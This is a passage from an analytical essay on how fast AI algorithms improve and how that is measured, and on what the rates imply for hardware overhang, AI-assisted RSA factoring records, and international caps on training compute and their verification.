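A second problem is that the multiplier e^(bt/β) is the same for every model size, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for image classifiers. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the exponents change over time. These predicted held-out results almost as well as the main version, so the data are compatible both with progress that is the same at every model size and with progress that varies with size.

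In a version of the equation with a separate term for Transformers, the design lowers the loss by a constant 4.6%, equivalent to using 6.6 times as much compute at 10²² FLOP. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues measured imply a gain of about 1,300 times at that amount of compute. If the true gain is anywhere near 1,300, the equation has probably attributed much of the Transformer's benefit to its terms for time, where it looks like steady progress from many small inventions.

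Researchers mostly observe new methods at large compute budgets and old ones at small budgets. Applying the fitted multiplier to a small modern model therefore assumes a gain that few people have measured. Ho and colleagues say their work offers no compelling evidence that a full set of modern techniques would let an extremely small model match a much larger one.

### Eight models and one invention

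An invented dataset shows how these problems combine. The old method has an error of (C/C₀)^(−0.08) and the new one (C/C₀)^(−0.10), where C is the training budget and C₀ is the budget at which the two errors are equal. Laboratories switch to the new method in year 3 and make no other improvements. They train two models a year, and budgets grow tenfold each year.

| Year | Method | Smaller budget | Error | Larger budget | Error |
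|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | 10² C₀ | 69% | 10⁴ C₀ | 48% |
| 2 | Old | 10³ C₀ | 58% | 10⁵ C₀ | 40% |
| 3 | New | 10⁴ C₀ | 40% | 10⁶ C₀ | 25% |
| 4 | New | 10⁵ C₀ | 32% | 10⁷ C₀ | 20% |

A researcher who knows only the dates, budgets and errors fits a simplified version of Ho's equation by least squares and gets

log₁₀(error) = 0.08 − 0.09 × log₁₀(C/C₀) − 0.036 × year.

One year lowers the error as much as multiplying compute by 2.5 (raising log₁₀(C) by 0.036/0.09 = 0.4). The researcher reports that the compute needed to reach a given error halves every nine months. The equation explains 98% of the variation in log error, so the fit looks sound.

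Methods improved only once. The fitted rate implies a 16-fold gain over the three years at every budget. The real gain is 2.5-fold if the new method has to match the old one at 10² C₀, and 56-fold if the two are compared at the new method's largest budget, 10⁷ C₀.

The post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that Ho's method likewise counts the Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM as continuing progress.

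A fitted equation spreads the gain from one invention over the whole period, but its annual rate falls if no other invention follows. In the invented data, the new method's efficiency relative to the old one keeps growing by 78% a year for as long as budgets grow tenfold. But if the researcher adds two more years of models trained with the new method and refits the equation, the annual rate drops from 2.5-fold to 1.7-fold, while the total gain stays at about 15-fold.

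### Does the estimate need cutting by a factor of nine?

Correlation between compute and date makes estimates of the rate of progress imprecise. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that these estimates can also be biased, because some laboratories have better methods than others in any given year and may choose their compute budgets accordingly.

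Whitfill simplifies Ho's equation by keeping only the data term, and adds ε for how far a laboratory's methods are ahead of the average for that year:

ln(loss) = constant − β ln(D) − bt − βε.

Researchers don't observe ε, so they fit the equation without it. If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes some of their advantage to the data and underestimates the rate of progress, b/β. If laboratories with weaker methods compensate by using more data, the fit overestimates the rate. Either seems possible. In Whitfill's simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between ε and ln(D) was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

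The suggestion of a large overestimate comes from separately comparing Ho's fitted β of 0.04 with the value of about 0.37 from experiments that hold the method fixed. The estimated rate of progress is b/β, so using the experimental value would make it about nine times lower. Gundlach and colleagues describe this as a possible reduction of about an order of magnitude in estimated progress. The reduction applies to the exponential growth rate, so a total gain of 22,000-fold would shrink to about 3-fold, not to the 2,400-fold that dividing the total by nine would give.

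The calculation changes β but not b, although Whitfill's own proof shows that the bias affects both. Let s be the yearly increase in ln(D). The proof implies that b + βs is the same for the fitted values as for the true ones, because the total fall in loss over time doesn't change. Attributing more of that fall to data leaves less to attribute to methods. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.37 therefore lowers b from 0.036 to 0.036 − 0.33s, which is negative if training sets grew by more than about 12% a year. They almost certainly did, which would mean methods were getting worse, contrary to an assumption of the proof. Selection therefore can't plausibly explain the whole gap between 0.04 and 0.37.

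The two exponents aren't really comparable, because the experimental formula has a separate term for irreducible loss and Ho's main equation doesn't. Ho and colleagues show that the two curves still have similar slopes between roughly 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP, where many of their models fall. Hoffmann's original formula also has a data exponent of 0.28, which would make the factor seven rather than nine. Whitfill calls the factor of nine "very much a first-pass argument". The bias could be large, but its direction is unknown, and the factor of nine can't be used to correct for it.

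### From loss to benchmark scores

Text loss is a poor measure for recent models, because developers often don't publish it and care more about what a model can do. Individual benchmarks don't last long enough to replace it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 38 of them into a single capability scale covering 179 models, and fits

capability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where b now stands for the quality of a model's methods and data.

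To separate the effect of compute from that of time, the paper measures k within three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family contains several sizes trained with the same recipe, so differences within a family come from compute. The average k is 0.168. With that slope, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

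This method improves on the earlier one, but it relies on twelve models from one company. The estimated rate is 4 using the slope from Llama 2 and 20 using the slope from Llama 3.1. The method also assumes that all other models have the same slope as Llama. If newer methods scale better, k should rise over time. The newest of the three families has the lowest k, but the paper considers that value suspect.

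Other ways of analysing the same scores give very different rates. Fitting one line through all the models gives a k of 0.22, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. This lowers the rate to between 2.7 and 3.5. An ordinary regression on compute and date gives a rate of 20. The paper also looks for later models that reached a similar capability to earlier ones with less compute. Across ten overlapping capability ranges, this method gives rates from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10.

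Such direct comparisons require few assumptions but can be very misleading. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to a 244-million-fold improvement per year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) also draws lines through the most compute-efficient models. For models from 2023 to 2025, it finds that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, including gains from post-training. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's statistical model gives a factor of 3 a year, with an interval of 2 to 40. Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026 was a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

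Changes in network design can't easily explain a rate of 10 times per year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, although both are Transformers. Epoch AI attributes much of the gain to better data, and much of the rest to a few methods that help more as training budgets grow.

### How much of it is data?

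Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the first explanation by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model, and one public collection of text. They trained models with every recipe on every collection and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. This is a cross-era test with data in place of hardware. Training compute ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

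At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and switching from the GPT-2 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the change of text accounts for about two-thirds of the sum of the two gains. Changing both improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year.

Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each collection explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. The compute figures suggest more overlap, since independent savings would multiply to 44-fold, but 1.57-fold a year for six years compounds to only 15-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined components of the Transformer.

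The result may not hold at larger budgets, where filtering out poor text helps less. Many changes to recipes keep very large training runs stable but have no measurable effect at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Both effects would reduce data's share at the frontier.

The size of the text collections has the opposite effect. The 2019 collection has only about 9 billion tokens, and Hoffmann's formula gives about 7 billion as the right amount for a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP. With a much larger budget, a developer would have to repeat the old text many times, so the advantage of newer, larger collections should grow. One of them, the Pile, did worse than the 2019 collection in these experiments, but Patel and Han expect the reverse at larger scales.

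The cost of matching GPT-2 gives a rough check on their low rate. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and Karpathy's program nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. By the post's guess, this 600-fold saving combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from data, 5 from learning algorithms and 2.5 from fitting the program to its hardware. Without the factor for cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year. This comparison is close to a match at the old budget, and the rate is well below those for frontier models.

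### What each rate holds fixed

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Fixed target | Budget and reference | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7-fold | Text loss | Budgets rise; no single reference | Changes |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | 6-fold | Combined benchmark score | Budgets rise; slope from Llama | Changes |
| The same, direct comparisons | 2- to 400-fold | Narrow range of that score | Later models with smaller budgets; first model in the range | Changes |
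| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | Existing level of capability | Most compute-efficient models over time | Changes |
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | Average score on ten benchmarks | Up to 10¹⁹ FLOP; GPT-2 recipe with 2019 text | Varied separately |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Text loss | Budgets rise to 2023 levels; LSTM | Fixed |

Some of these estimates differ because they measure different things. Patel and Han's 1.57 covers pretraining on public text at small budgets, while MIRI's 16 to 60 covers everything a developer can do to catch up with an existing model, so they could both be right. Catching up can include distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, just as a chess match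 excludes the compute used to create Stockfish's network. In both cases, whether to count that compute depends on the purpose of the comparison.

The estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* use the same scores but range from 2.7 to 20, mostly because they differ on how much capability a model gains from extra compute when its methods stay the same. Definitions explain little of the spread. The size of that gain is a question of fact, as is whether Patel and Han's split between data and recipes holds at 10²⁵ FLOP. More published models won't settle either question if compute, data and methods keep improving together. Whitfill recommends running experiments that randomly assign compute or algorithms or, if that isn't possible, finding an outside event that changed laboratories' compute without changing the quality of their methods.

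## What this does to estimates of hardware overhang

People also use rates of algorithmic progress to forecast what better software could get out of existing computers. The term "hardware overhang" refers to two situations. One is unused potential, where today's machines could do much more with better programs. The other is accumulated compute, where a law, a treaty or a voluntary pause holds back AI development while factories keep making chips, and developers can use all of them at once when the restriction ends.

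How much compute accumulates during a pause depends mostly on investment. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year. If data centres kept growing at that pace through a five-year pause, the first training run afterwards could be 1,300 times as large as the last one before the pause. But companies would have less reason to build data centres they couldn't use for training. If only the chips improved, at the 30% a year that Hippke measured for desktop processors, that run would be less than four times as large.

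Co-adaptation would probably spread the effects of such a jump over time. After five years of small training runs, researchers would have methods that suit small runs. Some of these would be wrong at a much larger scale, as was Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Capability would rise at once with the extra compute, then rise again as researchers found what works at the new scale.

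### Ten years of unused potential in chess

*Measuring hardware overhang* uses chess experiments to estimate how much of the hardware's potential went unused. It puts the overhang at slightly more than ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute, because Stockfish 8 could play at Kasparov's level on an old PC. Hippke infers that future algorithms will probably use today's hardware more efficiently by a similar factor.

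The two figures agree only if hardware doubles in speed every 12 to 18 months. At the 2013 to 2021 rate of 30% a year, a gain of two to three orders of magnitude would equal 18 to 26 years of hardware progress. The factor is therefore safer to apply to other periods than the number of years.

Hippke worries about an overhang because creating a neural network takes far more compute than running it. Suppose a developer spends 90 days and 10²⁶ FLOP training a model that needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to write one token. If the same computers then ran the model as efficiently as they trained it, they could write 64 million tokens a second, enough for 1.3 million copies at 50 tokens a second each. In practice, writing text usually uses the chips less efficiently than training does. A better algorithm that also ran on older machines would increase the number of copies.

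The inference from chess depends on three assumptions, the most doubtful of which is that someone could have found the better algorithm with the old hardware. Christiano describes the 50-fold saving over Fritz as what a chess project would have gained if it had "literally come back in time" with 20 years of progress. Programmers in 1995 didn't have that progress and couldn't have run the test games used to develop Stockfish, so they may have been unable to use the 1995 PC's full potential.

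Integer programming is a better example of an overhang that people could have used, because CPLEX's tenfold speedup in 1998 came largely from ideas published long before.

Estimates of overhang also depend on whether the old machine had enough memory. For Stockfish 8 the correction is small, because the rating points lost to a smaller hash table are worth less than half a doubling of compute near Kasparov's level. The problem is more serious for neural networks. Hippke notes that if advanced AI needs specialised chips with a lot of memory, the huge stock of older computers may be useless for it. The overhang would then grow only as fast as factories produced the new chips.

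The remaining assumption is that the compute used to develop the program can be ignored, which is wrong if the question is how soon a developer with only old machines could have written it.

All three assumptions tend to make the estimate too high. So does measuring a gain at a large compute budget and applying it to a small one. For instance, Stockfish 17's lead over Stockfish 14 grows with the time allowed.

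The estimate is too low because nobody has spent the past twenty years improving chess programs for a 486. Hippke guesses that a version of Stockfish written for one might run a few times faster.

For chess, the errors that affect only how the program runs are modest, and neglect of old hardware probably matters more than memory limits. The uncertainty about whether anyone could have developed the program at the time is much larger and works in the opposite direction. Hippke's estimate of two to three orders of magnitude therefore seems fair for what a program from the future could have done on an old PC, but poor for what more research at the time would have achieved.

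### Two factoring records in 16 days

A recent case from cryptography shows unused potential in new machines. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a large number. In 1991, the company behind it published a list of such numbers as a challenge. In 2020, a team factored one of them, the 829-bit RSA-250. Schneier (2020) reports in *RSA-250 Factored* that this took about 2,700 core-years on Intel Xeon processors, spread over tens of thousands of machines.

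The record then stood for six years. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of Cognition, the company that makes the AI coding agent Devin, announced the factors of the 862-bit RSA-260 (Cook, *New RSA number factored*, 2026). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with the AI model Claude and published the factors in *RSA-896* (2026).

Neither record required a new algorithm. A small example shows the idea behind the existing one. To factor 1,649, take squares slightly above it and subtract 1,649:

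41² − 1,649 = 32 = 2⁵

43² − 1,649 = 200 = 2³ × 5².

Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 2⁸ × 5² = 80². The product 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114 when divided by 1,649, so 114² and 80² differ by a multiple of 1,649. This means 114 − 80 = 34 probably shares a factor with 1,649. The shared factor is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97. The number 42 does not help, because 42² − 1,649 = 115 = 5 × 23, and 23 is too large a prime to appear often in other remainders.

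For large numbers, programs use the number field sieve, a more elaborate version of this method. They first choose polynomials that keep the numbers to be split small. They then sieve to find billions of combinations, called relations, in which every number splits into small primes. Finally, they use linear algebra to find a set of relations whose product is a square.

Sieving is awkward for a GPU because it updates scattered entries in large tables, which suits a processor with big caches. An earlier project, *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units*, therefore left sieving to ordinary processors. It used the GPU only for the next step, checking which candidates split completely, because each check is independent of the others.

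kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* summarises Lu's technical account. Lu started from CADO-NFS, the open-source program the 2020 team had used, and moved both the sieving and the linear algebra to GPUs. Devin agents helped write and optimise the GPU code, tune the parameters and organise the computation.

| Stage | GPU-days | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
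| Choosing polynomials | 643 | Polynomials for the sieve |
| Sieving | 3,813 | 13.85 billion relations, 8.3 billion of them distinct |
| Linear algebra | 467 | A solution for a matrix with 656 million rows |

The main computation took about two weeks and would have cost about $414,000 at market prices. Lu estimates that sieving was about ten times cheaper than with the best publicly known earlier method.

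That estimate is plausible. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, told Hall in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation. At that ratio, sieving RSA-260 with the 2020 software and processors would have taken about 7,350 core-years. At five cents per core-hour, which is within the range cloud providers charge, that would cost about $3.2 million, ten times the roughly $320,000 that Lu's GPU sieving cost.

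Weis's computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. That is an average of about 1,100 GPUs, which were otherwise idle, as Ivezic (2026) notes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. The work needed to factor a number N with this method grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this formula, RSA-896 takes 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260. Weis used 2.2 times as many GPU-years, so the two programs were about equally efficient if the GPUs were similar. Lu had published the technical account on 9 September, and Weis may have learned from it.

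By the formula, RSA-896 also takes 6.7 times as much work as RSA-250. A tenfold fall in the cost of sieving, the most expensive stage, more than offsets that increase. Fitting an old method to newer chips was therefore enough to raise the record from 829 bits to 896 without a bigger budget.

### Does cheap retuning use up the overhang?

If AI agents can fit programs to new hardware quickly, less of the hardware's potential should go unused for years. The factoring records support this, but part of the six years without a record came from a lack of people willing to pay for the computation, rather than from the time needed for programming. RSA had stopped offering prizes long before, and Thomé called RSA-260 "certainly feasible".

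People were also already moving factoring to GPUs. *cuda-mpqs* (Heinrichs and Januszewski, 2026) describes a program that runs entirely on GPUs and factored a 512-bit number in July 2026. The program uses the quadratic sieve, a simpler method that is slower for very large numbers. Nobody has measured how long Lu or Weis would have needed without agents, so the case shows that retuning can now be fast, but not how much of the speed came from AI.

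The gain from retuning a program depends on how much effort people have already spent on it. Few users of factoring software were willing to pay for a GPU version, while the attention programs in language models have received much more work. FlashAttention-4 already reaches 71% of a B200's peak speed, so better use of the same units could make attention at most 1.4 times as fast. Cheap programming will probably speed up neglected software more than the programs that AI companies use most.

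Agents could also test the claim that neglect makes the chess estimate too low. They could optimise a modern engine for a 486 and measure the results on a real machine or an accurate simulation. If the engine became ten times faster, Hippke's experiment would have missed a tenfold overhang.

Retuning alone doesn't make every problem feasible. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), which on 1 December still listed 896 bits as the public record, estimates that a 2,048-bit key, a common size today, would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times as much work as an 896-bit one. By the formula above, an older 1,024-bit key would take only about 30 times as much, or 900 GPU-years, which would cost around $28 million at Lu's prices. That estimate may already be too high, because *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that agents working with cryptographers have since found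 a cheaper way to factor such keys.

### Does software mostly follow hardware?

Participants in the discussion that followed Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2021 post *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* also disagreed about how far software progress depends on hardware. Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist, criticised forecasts that estimate the computing power of a brain and then predict when computers will match it. Such forecasts are more useful if software keeps pace with hardware in a regular way than if one unexpected idea can greatly reduce the hardware required.

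Christiano thought that much software work consists of adapting to new scales of hardware. One participant agreed, saying that new algorithms don't work well on old hardware. Another asked for examples and replied that modern Stockfish beats historical engines given equal resources, except on old computers without enough memory to load it.

The reply is right that Stockfish 8 wins on old machines, but an engine can do that and still have adapted to new ones. The sign of adaptation is a smaller lead on old hardware, and Stockfish 8's lead does shrink on 386-era computers. There are also examples of the kind requested in the reply, such as MapleSat19, which lost to an older solver on a Pentium III.

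The best argument against Christiano's view is that, even if software adapts to current hardware, better software could still change the hardware needed for human-level AI by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and such advances would be much harder to predict than faster chips. Gains of that size are mathematically possible. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰ of them when n is 100, while one that takes n³ steps needs only a million. But the differences have been far smaller where people have run old and new programs against each other, and no one has shown that intelligence is a problem where such gains are possible.

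Christiano's best reply came from the comparison with Fritz, in which modern software would have given a 50-fold saving and modern hardware a far larger one. If that is typical, a project with a 20-year lead in software would have had a large but limited advantage. Christiano added that the ratio would be much more extreme for Deep Blue, which used far more hardware than Fritz, and that software matters more for reaching 2015 performance.

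Another participant turned this into a simple formula. Suppose that, leaving out constants,

Elo = ln(ln C) + t,

where C is compute and t is time, which stands for better software. If compute grows as e^t, then ln(ln C) = ln t, and Elo rises at a rate of 1/t + 1. The hardware part, 1/t, is larger at first and the software part is larger once t exceeds 1. The balance between hardware and software therefore changes during the history of a single problem.

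The formula seems to leave out adaptation, because software adds the same number of points at every budget. Converted into compute, it implies the opposite. If software improves for a period s, the new program can match the old one at budget C with a budget C′ for which

ln(ln C′) + s = ln(ln C), so C′ = C^(e^(−s)) and f(C) = C^(1 − e^(−s)).

The compute-equivalent gain grows as a power of the budget, as it does between LSTMs and Transformers. Two people can therefore look at the same results and disagree about whether software adapts to hardware, if one measures the gain in rating points and the other in compute.

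### Caps on training compute

Some proposals for controlling AI would cap the compute that anyone may use in a training run. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Forethought. The draft assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, regulators would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP within five years to keep capability constant. The draft therefore also calls for a ban on research into better algorithms, although it describes such a ban as "controversial and normally a bad idea".

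The case for banning research depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. The table shows how quickly a fixed cap would lose its effect at four rates that researchers have estimated or assumed.

| Basis of the rate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Fall over five years | Years until a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, catching up with existing models (low end) | 16-fold | 1 million-fold | 1.7 |
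| Draft treaty | 3-fold | 243-fold | 4.2 |
| Forethought, at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.9-fold | 25-fold | 7.2 |
| Patel and Han, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57-fold | 9.5-fold | 10 |

Forethought argues that caps should work better than the draft assumes. If most past gains grew with compute, developers who can't increase their compute will see slower progress, and there is less need to ban or monitor research. The argument is sound in that rates measured at the frontier include gains that appear only as compute budgets grow. But it rests mainly on pretraining loss, whereas a regulator cares about what a model can do. The high rates in the table include gains from better data, learning from larger models' outputs and other training after pretraining, and a cap on the size of single runs may do little to slow these.

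The largest recent gains may come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, in which a model reasons step by step and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Forethought suspects that these gains also depend on scale. A model that almost never succeeds gives the method little to reinforce, and small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. But nobody has measured how the compute-equivalent gain varies with budget. It would be hard to measure because this training comes last, so its results depend on all the earlier stages, and because its main benefit may be on tasks unlike those used in training.

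A cap could also slow progress by making new methods harder to discover. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each. The compute needed for the more demanding ones doubled every year. Even so, about half of the 36 could have been developed under a cap as low as the compute used to train GPT-2, or with hardware no more powerful than eight H100 GPUs. Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

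Barnett's conclusion conflicts with Forethought's less than it seems, because discovering a method may take much less compute than getting the full benefit from it. The smaller of the first Transformers took about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, so a cap of 10²⁴ would have allowed a run 300,000 times as large. The cap would not have prevented the discovery, but developers would have missed the part of the Transformer's advantage that appears only above 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting innovations also gives a small adjustment the same weight as the Transformer, so half of the innovations could account for much more or much less than half of the gain.

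### Rules that change the hardware

Governments would also have to check that others were obeying a cap. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list algorithmic progress among the main difficulties. In one approach, inspectors locate the AI chips, and each data centre keeps a record of what its chips do. Inspectors rerun some of the recorded work, and the data centre has to show that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. When better methods reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, fewer unexplained chip-hours are enough to hide the training run.

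Another approach is to limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group but very slow links to the outside. Such a group could still send text to users, but couldn't exchange the much larger amounts of data that training across groups normally requires.

However, a single group of 128 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 230 days. After one year of threefold progress, it could train an equally capable model in 76 days. Groups of this size would therefore be too large for enforcing a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, though they might work for a much higher one.

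Limits on hardware also give developers a reason to adapt their algorithms. DeepSeek designed its model around the slower links of the chips that export rules allowed it to buy. A limit on connections would favor training methods that exchange less data, and Scher and Thiergart expect such methods to improve. Regulators who test a limit only against today's algorithms will probably overestimate how long it will work, especially if AI agents make retuning easy.

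Other proposals would let training runs grow while slowing research into algorithms. Forethought discusses *AI 2040*, which would allow runs to grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035, and doubts that anyone could hold back algorithms during this millionfold increase. With more compute, researchers would easily notice a method that scales well, even in a clumsy first version, and some methods that nobody has yet had a reason to try would become worthwhile. If this is right, limiting research is effective only if compute is limited too, but limiting compute alone may work for some time.

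### Rapid progress with fixed compute

Some forecasters expect AI systems that do AI research to improve their own software very quickly, even if total compute stays the same. Forethought argues that scale-dependent gains could make this less or more likely.

If the future resembles the past, they make it less likely. Progress at a constant budget has been slower than the usual estimates, and most of it came from the switch to Transformers, so automated researchers would start from a lower underlying rate of progress.

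If each level of compute has its own set of useful methods, we can learn little about how many are available at 10³² FLOP from how many are available at 10¹⁸. This could make rapid software progress more likely, because a developer who built much larger computers before automating research might find many methods that nobody had explored. In support, Forethought points out that a human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain but can do many things no other primate's can, and that good organisation probably helps 10,000 people more than it helps ten.

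Measurements support the argument for slower progress, at least for pretraining. The argument for faster progress is mainly a reason to be less certain, since there could also be fewer useful methods left to find for larger computers. It still suggests that automated research would have more to discover just after a large increase in compute than after years at the same level. A pause that let chips accumulate could therefore be followed by unusually fast progress in software as well as a jump in training budgets.
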